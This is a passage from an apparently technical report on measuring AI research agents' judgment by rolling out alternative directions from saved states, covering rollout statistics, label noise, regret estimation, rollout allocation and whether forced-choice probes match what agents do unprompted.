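| Rollouts per branch | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 20.1% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 75.5% | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| 33 | 93.6% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

If a coin toss breaks ties, 33 rollouts give the right ranking 94.9% of the time. Five rollouts put the wrong direction ahead as often as a single rollout does, because they break many of the ties a single rollout would leave, and some of those break the wrong way.

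At fourteen hours per rollout, ranking the branches of this fork would take 924 GPU-hours. Halving the gap between their success rates roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed, so rates of 55% and 45% would require 134 per branch.

Using a finer score than pass or fail can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In the bug-report project, the scores of the four rollouts in each direction have variances of about 3.3 and 18, and the averages differ by 3 points. The same calculation gives (1.645 / 3)² × 21.3 ≈ 6.4, which rounds up to seven rollouts per branch. This figure is rough because four rollouts give a poor estimate of a variance.

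### What wrong labels do to a score

Let a be the share of forks at which a judge picks the truly better direction, and e the share of labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

apparent score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With one untied pair per fork, e is 0.31, so a judge who is right 90% of the time scores only 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 65%. A perfect judge scores 69%, and one who guesses scores 50%.

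A judge with a true accuracy of 70% would score about 58%, so a real gap of 20 points between it and another judge shrinks to less than 8. Telling the two judges apart takes about eleven times as many forks as it would with perfect labels.

An evaluator who knows e can solve the formula for a, but the result is sensitive to mistakes in e. If the evaluator took e to be 0.25, the 65% judge would appear to have a true accuracy of 80%. The formula's assumption that labels and judges err independently is also doubtful. Both err most often on close calls, so they agree somewhat more than the formula predicts. The parallel forks in TASTE-BENCH, which have a single recorded result per direction, face this problem, and nobody has measured their e.

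### How much agents' results vary from one saved state

Researchers estimated the value of intermediate steps this way before they applied the method to agents. Math-Shepherd (2023) completed mathematical solutions several times from each step and, in one version, marked the step as good if any completion reached the right answer. VinePPO (2024) averaged the results of extra completions from intermediate steps and used the average in training instead of a learned estimate.

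Running many rollouts per branch is slow when an agent has to play them out. *ProAct* (2026) used a random player to finish its rollouts because a fairly small language model needed three to six seconds for each step of a game. In the number puzzle 2048, the random player completed over 1,000 rollouts in less than three seconds. Averaging that many nearly removes the noise, but the result measures how good each branch is when the rest of the game is played at random.

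More direct measurements come from tasks far shorter than a research project. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used a simulated back office where agents issue refunds and correct stock records. They restored each recorded run to the state before its first irreversible action, repeated the action the agent had taken, and let the same agent continue from there five times. The environment was deterministic, so the agent caused all the variation between continuations.

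They kept a failed run only if at most one of its five continuations succeeded, and a successful run only if at least four did. This filter removed 40 of the 143 runs, including 24 of the 65 successes. It is still coarse, because a failed run whose continuations each had a true 40% chance of success would pass about a third of the time.

*RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measured how much time a saved state spares a coding agent after a crash, using 53 pairs of branches from 24 points in software repair tasks. In each pair, one branch recovered from the new saved state and the other from an earlier one. The first saved state in a task spared the agent 121.9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 33.1 seconds between repeats, so even one pair was informative.

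For later saved states, the noise was 15.0 seconds and the measured effect was 14.4 seconds. The 14.4 seconds seems to be an average of absolute values, since the signed average was close to zero. With two pairs per state, noise alone would make that average about 8.5 seconds, so the true effect is probably smaller than 14.4. Akewar and Ranjan estimate that measuring an effect of this size at a single saved state would take about ten times as many repeats.

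The variation can be much larger. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs of one model on the same office task, from an identical starting state, scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1. The researchers picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it isn't typical. In robotics, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) retested the same controllers with objects in the same places. The outcome changed in 40 of 120 cases, nearly as many as the 44 expected if each attempt succeeded or failed independently at the controller's average success rate.

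### Average judgment from one rollout per branch

An evaluator who only wants to know how good an agent's choices are on average doesn't need a correct label for any fork. At each fork, let

D = result of the chosen direction − result of the rejected direction.

With one rollout per branch, the expected value of D equals Q(s, chosen) − Q(s, rejected). Each D is very noisy, but the average over many forks is an unbiased estimate of how much the agent's choices gain over the alternatives.

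This requires the evaluator to pick the forks and the agent to make its choice before anyone sees how the new branches end. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a similar result for training, namely that the average over fresh continuations is unbiased if the choice of forks depends only on the original run.

If an agent picks the better direction at 90% of forks like the 60/40 one, its chosen branches score 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points higher on average than the rejected ones. For an agent that guesses, the expected difference is zero. With 150 forks and one rollout per branch, the standard error is 5.7 points, which gives about an 80% chance that a 95% confidence interval will exclude zero. This design uses 300 rollouts, enough for only four forks at the 33 rollouts per branch needed to rank the directions at each fork. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend this kind of power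 calculation before any agent evaluation.

Canale and Soulis's results show that an average score can be stable even when the scores for individual runs are not. They asked GPT-6 Luna twice to propose a repair for each of 62 failed runs, and scored each repair by how much it raised the agent's success rate. The average gains were 37.1 and 33.5 points, but the two scores for the same run differed by 21 points on average. Some of that difference comes from changes in the proposed repair rather than rollout noise, because the model named the same step both times in only 74% of runs.

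Averages still need many rollouts. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) reports an evaluation with 50 rollouts on each of 54 task variants. When the researchers randomly drew six rollouts per variant, 324 in all, the overall score fell between 30.65 and 38.51 in 95% of draws.

For a fixed number of rollouts, more forks are better than more repeats. With n rollouts per branch at m forks, the variance of the average is

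(τ² + σ² / n) / m,

where τ² is the variance of the true differences between forks and σ² is the noise in one pair. Repeats reduce only the second term, while extra forks reduce both. The fork-allocation sweep in Counterfactual Rollout Replay pointed the same way for training.

However, the loss of precision from repeating can be small. In the example, 30 forks with five rollouts per branch have a standard error of 6.1 points, compared with 5.7 for 150 forks with one rollout per branch. Fewer forks also mean fewer lists of directions to write and check. The evaluator needs repeats at some forks anyway to separate τ² from σ².

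### The best observed branch looks too good

An average gain of 16 points is very good if the better direction leads by 20 points on average, but mediocre if it leads by 40. To know how much better the agent could have done, the evaluator needs the value of the best direction at each fork. The highest observed result overestimates this value on average.

Suppose both directions succeed exactly half the time, so the agent's true regret is zero whichever it chooses. With one rollout each, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. The best observed result therefore averages 0.75, while the chosen direction averages 0.5, giving an apparent regret of 0.25. With four equally good directions, the apparent regret rises to 0.44. More rollouts reduce this only slowly, and for two directions the apparent regret is still 0.12 with five rollouts per branch and 0.05 with 33.

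Some methods for finding the cause of a failure have this bias. *CausalFlow* holds a step responsible if any of K replacement actions leads to success. Suppose the replacements make no difference and the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding whenever it continues from that step. With five replacements, at least one would succeed 67% of the time, and *CausalFlow* would wrongly hold the step responsible. Canale and Soulis avoid this by subtracting the success rate after the agent's original action. The correction matters because simply restarting failed runs at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time.

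Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) show in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* that the best branch can owe much of its lead to luck. At intervals during a survival game, they made seven copies of the current state, let the same agent play each one for 20 steps, and continued the game from the most promising copy. This raised the final score by 12.8% in their main setting. But their stronger agent took the same first action in all seven copies at 84.9% of these points. Most of the gain came from keeping the luckiest version of a decision the agent would have made anyway. This helps if the goal is a high score, but a test of judgment would count the gain as regret for choices that were not mistakes.

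The remedy is to use separate rollouts for selecting and scoring. The evaluator picks the best direction from one set, then measures regret only in a second set. When both directions are equally good, regret in the second set averages zero, whichever direction the evaluator picked. The evaluator can also swap the two sets and average the results, so every rollout contributes to both steps.

This estimate is instead too low on average, because the branch that wins in the first set is sometimes not the best one. Suppose the agent chose B at the 60/40 fork, with a true regret of 20 points. With one rollout per branch in each set and ties broken by a coin toss, the separated estimate averages 12 points, while the estimate from the best observed branch averages 36. In general, the true average regret lies between the expected values of the two estimates, so reporting both gives a useful range.

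### Putting rollouts where they help

At a fork with several directions, equal numbers of rollouts waste computing on the ones that are clearly bad. In *successive elimination*, the evaluator runs every remaining direction once per round and drops any whose average trails the leader's by more than 2c. For k directions with scores between 0 and 1, a standard choice after t rounds is

c = √( ln(4kt² / δ) / (2t) ),

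where δ limits the chance of ever dropping the best direction. At the 60/40 fork with δ = 0.05, this takes about 940 rounds, far more than 33, because the guarantee must hold after every round and for a gap of unknown size. With fourteen-hour rollouts, the evaluator would have to accept a weaker guarantee, for instance by running each direction five times and keeping the best two.

*Optimal computing budget allocation* starts from a fixed number of rollouts and divides them to maximise the chance of identifying the best direction. Every direction i except the leader gets a share proportional to

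(σᵢ / gapᵢ)²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of its results and gapᵢ is its distance from the leader. The leader's number is its own standard deviation times the square root of the sum of (Nᵢ / σᵢ)² over the others, where Nᵢ is the number that direction i receives.

Suppose the bug-report fork has a third direction worth 70%, and results vary equally in all three. Of 60 rollouts, the rule would give 29 each to the directions worth 81% and 78%, and 2 to the third. With only two directions, the rule gives more rollouts to the one with more variable results. Four rollouts of corrected labels and eight of the larger model would rank the two directions about as reliably as seven of each.

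The evaluator has to estimate the gaps and standard deviations from a few early rollouts, so a good direction that does badly in those rollouts may not get any more, and its recorded average then stays too low. For example, if a direction succeeds half the time but gets a second rollout only when the first succeeds, its recorded success rate averages 37.5%. Using fresh rollouts for scoring solves this problem too.

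Akewar and Ranjan set a much simpler rule in advance. They ran two pairs of branches from every saved state, and a third pair from the five states where the faster branch differed between the first two pairs. This probably exaggerates the effects slightly, because when the first two pairs err in the same direction, there is no third pair to correct them.

The evaluator can also move rollouts from less noisy forks to noisier ones, since noise is often concentrated in a few places. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of one coding agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, so all the variation in passing came from the other 16. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), groups of runs that had diverged more by step 15 were more likely to end with mixed results. When a group with mixed results was randomly paired with one without, the mixed group had diverged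 more about 77% of the time.

*Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that starts more rollouts from states with mixed outcomes. In a test of research judgment, mixed outcomes alone are a poor reason to add runs, because two directions that each succeed half the time have highly variable results even though neither is better.

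When comparing two agents with the same executor finishing the branches, the evaluator can save runs more safely by running only the forks where the agents choose different directions. Where they choose the same direction, the difference between their scores is zero.

### Shared random seeds

Some of the luck in a rollout has nothing to do with the direction. In the bug-report project, a lucky split between training and validation data could help both branches. If the evaluator gives both the same split, part of that luck cancels:

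variance of the difference = Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B).

At the 60/40 fork, a correlation of 0.5 between the paired results would reduce the rollouts needed per branch from 33 to 17. If the correlation were so strong that B succeeded only when its paired A run did, 11 would be enough.

Sharing a seed within a pair doesn't bias the average difference, because each branch's results still have the right distribution. Each new pair needs a fresh seed.

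An evaluator can share only some of the randomness between two research branches. Admoni and colleagues could control the randomness of their game, and giving all the copies the same randomness substantially reduced the spread in their results. This is harder with language-model agents. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that shared randomness is difficult to arrange once the agents' contexts diverge, and leaves it to future work. After the first different word, the same random number no longer selects the same next word. Akewar and Ranjan couldn't set the agent's seed at all. An evaluator can still share the data splits, the test examples and, where they suit both branches, the starting weights.

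### Near-ties

If branch A succeeded 51% of the time and branch B 49%, ranking them correctly 95% of the time would take almost 3,400 rollouts per branch. An evaluator who requires a gap of at least 5 percentage points to count a decision as genuine could instead treat the two branches as equally good.

Showing that two directions differ by less than the margin also takes many rollouts. Failing to find a difference is not enough, as Canale and Soulis point out about the models at the top of their ranking, whose intervals extend about 10 points either way. If both directions succeed about half the time, a 90% interval for the difference fits inside a 5-point margin only with at least 542 rollouts per branch, even when the observed rates are identical.

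Most close forks will therefore stay unresolved. The evaluator should report them as a separate category instead of dropping them or forcing a label on them. The evaluator can still include them in an average difference, because a near-tie adds almost nothing to it on average, whichever direction the agent picks.

### Error bars when forks come from the same run

Five forks from one run are weaker evidence than five from separate runs. They share a task and part of a history, so an agent that has misunderstood the project may choose badly at all of them. Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies it to repeated trials of the same question. For forks, the groups are runs, and with m forks per run the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

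1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 150 forks come from 30 runs, five from each, and the agent chooses either well at all five or badly at all five. With one rollout per branch, ρ is 0.03, because the independent noise in each rollout is much larger than the variation that forks from the same run share. The true standard error is then about 6% larger than a calculation that ignores the runs would give. With ten rollouts per branch, ρ rises to 0.23 and the true standard error is 39% larger. Ignoring the runs therefore understates the standard error most in tests that repeat each branch many times.

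A *cluster bootstrap* handles this without an estimate of ρ. The evaluator draws 30 runs at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, keeps all of each run's forks and rollouts, and recomputes the average. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. If several runs attempt the same task, the evaluator should draw tasks instead of runs.

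Akewar and Ranjan resampled whole tasks in their bootstrap because each task supplied several pairs of branches. With the later saved states, the agent took 1.1 seconds longer on average, with an interval from 9.5 seconds longer to 8.4 seconds shorter. There were only ten tasks, and a bootstrap over so few groups tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Adding more forks from the same ten tasks wouldn't fix that.

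The agent's own answer can also vary. Canale and Soulis's intervals don't include this variation because most models answered only once per failed run. An evaluator can question many copies of the agent at each fork, without any new rollouts, and replace the single answer with the share of copies that pick each direction.

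## Studies that ran every option and scored the choice

Few studies have run the options that a research agent rejected. The ones that did used small experiments or short programs to limit the resources needed, and they ran each option only once.

### Five small experiments from one paper

Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on natural language processing, along with their code. For each paper, every model proposed five small experiments, each testing whether a direction deserves a larger study. It did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of four copies, in which two drafted experiments, a third criticised them and a fourth chose the final five. One single-researcher run produced nothing because the model's provider refused its requests, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

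For each of five experiments, the agent set a threshold that the main result had to pass. Before anything ran, it estimated each experiment's probability of passing and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. An executor running Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol then attempted all five without seeing the ranking, with at most 45 minutes on one GPU for each. Three auditors, running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, read the plans and results and ranked each set of five by research value. The experiment with the best average rank counted as the right answer.

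The agent's first choice was the right answer in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But always choosing the experiment the agent wrote first did about as well; the agent beat that rule by only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). A fresh copy of the same model also did about as well, although it had read only the paper and the five plans and couldn't search the literature or look at the code.

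The forecasts gave a similar result. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, and the fresh copies were within 0.006 of that, a difference that could easily be chance. Always forecasting the average pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240. The agents could therefore predict their experiments' outcomes to some extent, but not measurably better than a reader of their plans.

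The reason the first-written experiment does so well is less clear. Agents may write down their best idea first, so the order already reflects their judgment and a later ranking adds little. They ranked that experiment top in 47% of sets. However, the agents also tended to start with obvious follow-ups. One paper's appendix gives an argument that a faster decoding method is correct, and all eight single researchers and teams from the four larger models began with the same check of that argument. Across all the papers, the first-written experiment was on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth. The auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so the agents and auditors may simply share a preference for them.

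Position bias could also have contributed, because the agent saw its experiments numbered in the order it had written them. Shuffling the experiments before asking for the ranking would have tested this.

### What the auditors' favourite measures

The auditors ranked the experiments after seeing the results. They preferred sound experiments that had passed their threshold, mostly because these gave clearer evidence. A sensible but risky experiment that failed could therefore rank below a safe one that passed. The agents' first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%, so some of the 38% may reflect a preference for safe experiments.

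Using the thresholds as the answer key would be worse, because an agent that set strict ones would look like a poor judge. On one paper, four sets included a test of whether a model's own errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. Reviewers read all four results as supporting the idea, but three passed because their agents had required a difference of 5 points, and the fourth failed because its agent had required 8.

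No human checked the auditors' rankings, and two of the three auditor models were also test-takers and executors. Kanke tested whether the auditors notice faults by having another model plant one defect in a copy of each of ten finished experiments. A majority of the auditors flagged eight of the ten altered copies and none of the originals. The auditors' ratings of research value agreed moderately well, at 0.56 to 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their ratings of whether the executor had followed the plan agreed much less, at 0.09 to 0.32.

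Each model also produced only one set per paper in each role, and each experiment had only one accepted implementation. Kanke reran the executors' code on a fresh machine, and of the 407 experiments with both an original and a rerun value, only 4 changed between passing and failing. This suggests the code is reliable, although fixed random seeds would make any rerun look stable, and it doesn't show what a second implementation would find. The auditors judged 18% of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 to be unsound, compared with 3% of those by GPT-6.1 Sol. The two executors worked on different papers, which may explain some of the gap. One executor normally handled all five experiments in a set, so comparisons within a set, which are the ones that matter for the agent's choice, are fairer.

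Finally, the agents knew that all five experiments would run however they ranked them. Kanke acknowledges that an agent might think harder if its ranking determined which experiments ran, and suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own proposals and letting it change the plan after the first results.

### Choosing between two versions of a program

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used measured scores instead of auditors. Their research agent, AIRA-dojo, searches for a good machine-learning program by building a tree of programs. It takes the program with the best validation score so far, writes a changed version, runs it and adds it to the tree. Two changed versions of the same program, called *siblings*, share an earlier history, so they are two directions from one fork.

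The researchers took 1,000 pairs of sibling programs from old runs on 40 tasks involving images, video or audio. A model read both programs, the plans behind them and the scores of earlier programs, then picked the more promising one. The right answer was the sibling whose *subtree* (the program itself and everything the agent later developed from it) reached the higher test score. A program that starts badly can therefore be the right answer if it leads to something good.

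| How the model chose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, by reasoning | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, by reasoning | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by reasoning | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, after reading all three models' arguments | 69.4% |
| GPT-5, with 5 minutes of pilot experiments | 78.5% |
| GPT-5, with 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| GPT-5, with 4 hours | 84.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. In the pilot experiments, the model ran low-compute versions of both programs. Five minutes of these runs raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points, far more than switching to another model did. Finding an answer with little time and compute is a large part of research judgment, and a forced-choice probe that only lets the agent read and answer does not test this skill.

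Models chose correctly more often when their reasoning used the project's history. Those that cited at least five different earlier scores were right 81.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for those that cited none. This may be partly because pairs with a lot of relevant history are easier to judge.

The accuracies also depend on the researchers' decision to drop pairs whose normalised test scores differed by less than 0.01. On a similar set that included such near-ties, GPT-5 scored 59.0% with its best prompt, although other settings may also have differed.

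### How the search affects the label

Foster and colleagues acknowledge a bias in their answer key. The agent always continues from its best-scoring program, so a sibling with a good first score gets more descendants and so more chances at a high score.

Suppose two siblings are equally promising, and every program in either subtree has the same chance of scoring well. If one subtree contains m programs and the other n, the first contains the best program with probability

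m / (m + n).

With 10 programs against 2, that is 83%. The first sibling would usually be labeled the better direction, although its first score may only have been slightly luckier.

A model can therefore do well on this test by predicting only the first score. Pilot experiments measure something close to that score, so the table may overstate how much they help in judging long-term promise. Continuing both siblings for the same number of steps would remove this advantage, but the evaluator would have to run new branches instead of using existing ones.

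### When the choice decides what runs

Foster and colleagues base their main claims on a live test, which doesn't use the biased label. They ran AIRA-dojo ten times on each of 20 other tasks, which involved text or tables, and gave each run 24 hours on one GPU. At each step, the agent used Qwen3.6-27B to write 15 candidate programs. The same model then compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Because one model both wrote and chose the programs, the gain can't come from a stronger model doing the choosing.

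The score is 0 for the worst result any agent achieved on a task and 1 for the best published result when the benchmark appeared:

| How the agent chose among its candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning | 0.711 |
| With pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Ran them all and took the best validation score | 0.748 |
| Ran them all and took the best test score | 0.759 |

The last two rows are *oracles*, for which the researchers counted only the time of the chosen candidate. Reasoning closed 42% of the gap between random choice and the validation oracle. Pilot experiments closed 70%, even though their running time counted towards the 24 hours. The researchers didn't count the time spent reasoning, about 40 minutes per run, but counting it would only lower the reasoning score to 0.708.

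The oracles pick the candidate with the best immediate score, so they aren't a true upper limit. An agent could in principle beat them by recognising a candidate that scores lower at first but would lead to better results later.

The evidence for an improvement is fairly weak. On a randomly chosen task, a run with reasoning beat a run without it 59.2% of the time (95% interval starting at 50.7%). For pilot experiments, the figure was 59.1% (interval starting at 50.2%). Both methods probably help, but pilots show no sign of being better than reasoning alone by this measure.

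Afterwards, the researchers scored all the candidates from each step, including the rejected ones, and computed

selection advantage = score of the chosen candidate − average score of all candidates.

Selection advantage and regret add up to the gap between the best candidate and the average one, so for any given list of candidates, a larger advantage means less regret.

Random choice had an advantage of about zero, and pilot experiments had the largest. Runs with a larger advantage also ended with higher final scores (a correlation of 0.55). Part of that correlation may come from pooling the three ways of choosing, since any other benefit of the better methods would contribute to it. The result is still valuable because it links the quality of individual choices to the outcome of a whole run. But nobody developed the rejected candidates further, so the advantage measures only the immediate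 quality of a choice.

### Research ideas before and after the work

In these search tasks, a score shows which program is better. Most research has no such score, so evaluators often ask experts to judge the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such judgments predict the outcome when someone carries out the ideas.

They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about it. Four or five reviewers, who didn't know where the idea came from, then scored each project. Other experts had already scored the ideas before the work began. These are the average scores out of 10:

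| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas came from an old model and all the ideas were about prompting techniques, so the comparison is weak evidence about the ideas of current models.

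The finding about the reviewers is more relevant to tests of judgment. Their scores before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the excitement scores had a moderately negative correlation. Noise explains some of this, since the reviewers changed and only one person carried out each idea. But the written reviews suggest another reason, which is that reviewers often assumed beforehand that the method would succeed. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments worked. Afterwards, reviewers could see small gains, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

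The people doing the work could also have made some ideas look worse than they were. They couldn't change the proposed method, but they could change datasets and measurements. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the conclusions.

### What results and expert ratings can each show

The *TASTE* benchmark uses only ratings made before any of the proposed work was done. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 model-written proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterward, agreement was 68% for judgments made with strong confidence.

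The benchmark keeps only those confident judgments, and only pairs that a researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The 77% human agreement therefore applies to clear-cut pairs, and people would agree less often on ordinary ones. Fable 5 had the best score, 60%, which is only narrowly above chance, and no other model did clearly better than guessing.

The recorded discussions help show what running the proposals would add. The researchers traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, but not how much novelty should count.

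Executing a research direction shows whether it works, at least with one executor and for projects small enough to run. It doesn't show whether the question was worth asking, since a program may score slightly higher without teaching anyone anything. Expert ratings can account for importance and cover projects that would take a year, but Si and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that such ratings predict how projects turn out.

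An evaluator could combine the two by having experts rate the usefulness of each possible result before anything runs, so that hindsight can't influence their ratings. In the bug-report project, they might rate how useful it would be to learn that a third of the labels are wrong, or that nearly all of them are right. Running the experiment then shows which result occurs.

### How much of the method each study carries out

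| Study | Restores a mid-project state | Lists directions | Asks for a choice | Runs every direction | Scores the choice against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanke | No | Five, by the agent | Yes, as a ranking | Once | Auditors' favourite |
| Foster and colleagues, sibling pairs | No | Two, from old runs | Yes | Recorded runs, continued unequally | Best score in each subtree |
| Foster and colleagues, live test | Not needed, as each program runs from the start | Fifteen, by the agent | Yes | Once, with only the winner continued | Average candidate |
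| Si and colleagues | No | One idea per person | No, reviewers score ideas | Once | No choice to score |
| Baig and colleagues | No | Two proposals | Yes | No | Researchers' preferences |
| TASTE-BENCH | No, only a written prefix | Two, from old runs | Yes | Recorded runs, at most one each | Recorded results |
| *TasteVal* | No | No | No, the Researcher decides freely | No | No single choice to score |

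None of these studies restores a research agent's half-finished project and runs each direction several times, and perhaps no published study does.

*ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a research agent that stops at the end of each stretch of work and chooses whether to resume from the current state or an archived one, and whether to extend the existing line of work or start a new one. An evaluator could easily turn these decisions into forced-choice probes. But the agent then follows only the option it chose, so its next stretch of work doesn't show whether another would have been better.

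The system in *Returning to Development States* (2026) saves a coding agent's whole sandbox at promising moments. If the agent fails, the system restores one of the saved sandboxes and starts a new agent there. The paper compares this with using the same number of tokens on attempts from the beginning, which tests whether going back helps, not whether the first agent chose badly. The new agent starts with an empty context, so it doesn't face the same decision as the first one.

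Yuan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both run alternatives from restored states, but they do so on tool-use and software tasks, and to train models. When Li and colleagues sampled two alternatives per step instead of one, the signal-to-noise ratio of their credit rose by 21%. It would have risen by 41% if luck in the alternative runs were the only source of noise, but the original run is also noisy, and they still had only one original run. This suggests that an evaluator should repeat the chosen direction as well as the rejected ones.

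Repeating Kanke's experiments would take a manageable amount of compute. Each took about 22 minutes of GPU time, including the rerun, or roughly 150 GPU-hours for all 415. Running five independent implementations of each would take about 750 GPU-hours, less than ranking the two directions at the 60/40 fork. This would show how much of the 38% depends on luck in a single run, but only for choices whose results arrive within an hour.

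## Whether an answer given at a pause matches what the agent does

A forced-choice probe records only what an agent answers when asked, but a laboratory that lets an agent run its own projects depends on what the agent does unprompted, hours into a run. The bug-report agent could pick the labels every time an evaluator asks and still train the larger model in most of its unsupervised runs.

### Three differences between a probe and a run

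A mismatch between a probe and a run can look like a single problem, but up to three things change at once:

- *Answering versus acting.* In the run, the agent starts work on a direction. In the probe, it names one from a list, and no work follows.
- *The agent in the run versus a fresh copy.* The agent in the run has the earlier steps in its context as its own messages and tool calls. A fresh copy of the same model reads them as a record of somebody else's project, and may find it easier to criticise a plan that it doesn't appear to have written.
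- *The full context versus a summary.* The agent has hours of commands, outputs and reasoning to draw on. A summary may fill one page, and its writer decides which details matter.

A TASTE-BENCH question differs from the original run in all three ways. Kanke's fresh copies, which had read only the paper and the five plans, differed in the last two ways from the agent that ranked its own experiments. Whether or not such comparisons show a mismatch, nobody can tell which difference is responsible for the result.

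### Four groups of copies from one saved state

An evaluator can separate the three differences by starting four groups of copies from hour six:

1. *Unprompted copies* continue the run without any question. The evaluator lets each one work until its direction is clear, perhaps for an hour, and classifies what it does.
2. *Asked copies* get the same context with the forced-choice question at the end.
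3. *Fresh copies with the record* get the same text as an attached log of a project, followed by the same question.
4. *Fresh copies with a summary* get one page instead of the log, followed by the same question.

Each group differs from the one before it in one respect. These are invented results for 100 copies per group:

| Group | Larger model | Correct the labels | Change in the share choosing labels |
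|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 70 | 30 | |
| Asked | 40 | 60 | +30 points |
| Fresh, with the record | 25 | 75 | +15 points |
| Fresh, with a summary | 45 | 55 | −20 points |

Comparing only the first and last groups would show a difference of 25 points, although answering instead of acting made a difference of 30. The other two changes partly cancel. With a slightly worse summary, the first and last groups could have matched by coincidence.

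The distance between two groups' choices is

½ × the sum over all directions d of |P(d) − Q(d)|,

where P(d) and Q(d) are the shares of each group that take direction d. This *total variation distance* is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the groups have no direction in common. Between the unprompted and asked copies it is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Unprompted copies that do something not on the list count as taking a further direction, which no asked copy can choose.

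Another measure is agreement, the probability that two copies, one drawn at random from each of these two groups, take the same direction. Here it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46%. Two unprompted copies agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so 46% is not as low as it seems. Agreement can also change while the distance stays the same. If all the asked copies had chosen the larger model, the distance would still be 0.3, but agreement would be 70%. An evaluator should therefore report both.

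The 95% interval for the 30-point difference runs from about 17 to 43 points with 100 copies per group, and from about 1 to 59 with 20. Chance also inflates the distance, because a distance can't be negative. If copies in both groups had a 70% chance of choosing the larger model, two groups of 20 would still differ by about 11 points on average. The evaluator should calculate the distance at each fork before averaging over forks, because pooling the counts would cancel out opposite mismatches at different forks.

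With the branches valued at 81 and 78, the average regret is 2.1 points for the unprompted copies and 1.2 for the asked copies. A probe would therefore underestimate the agent's regret when it works alone by almost half.

### Four premises behind the probe

Questioning a copy avoids the intrusiveness that Endsley tested in pilots, but the claim that a probe measures judgment during the run needs more than that. It rests on four premises:

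1. The agent was about to make this choice anyway.
2. It thinks about the question in the way it would have thought before acting.
3. It treats the question as part of its work.
4. Its earlier work influences its answer as much as it would influence its action.

If all four are true, a copy that is asked has the same reasons as an unprompted one and should choose each direction just as often. Each of the four is open to an objection.

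**The question reveals that a decision is due.** Without it, the agent at hour six may finish one training job and launch the next. From the probe, the agent learns that there are two directions to compare. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent built to plan its work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The paper concludes that getting such an agent to revise its beliefs explicitly would take dedicated support, such as prompts about beliefs. A forced-choice question may act as such a prompt and lead the agent to revise beliefs it would otherwise have left alone.

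Researchers also use similar questions to change what agents do. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) prompts an agent to consider whether it is abandoning directions after only a few failures or is stuck in one class of methods. The agent then saves a policy for when to change direction and follows it. A forced-choice probe is milder, but it also draws attention to the choice. To measure this effect, the evaluator could ask another group of copies to write one sentence about the state of the project and then carry on. If they change direction more often than the unprompted copies, the pause alone affects what they do.

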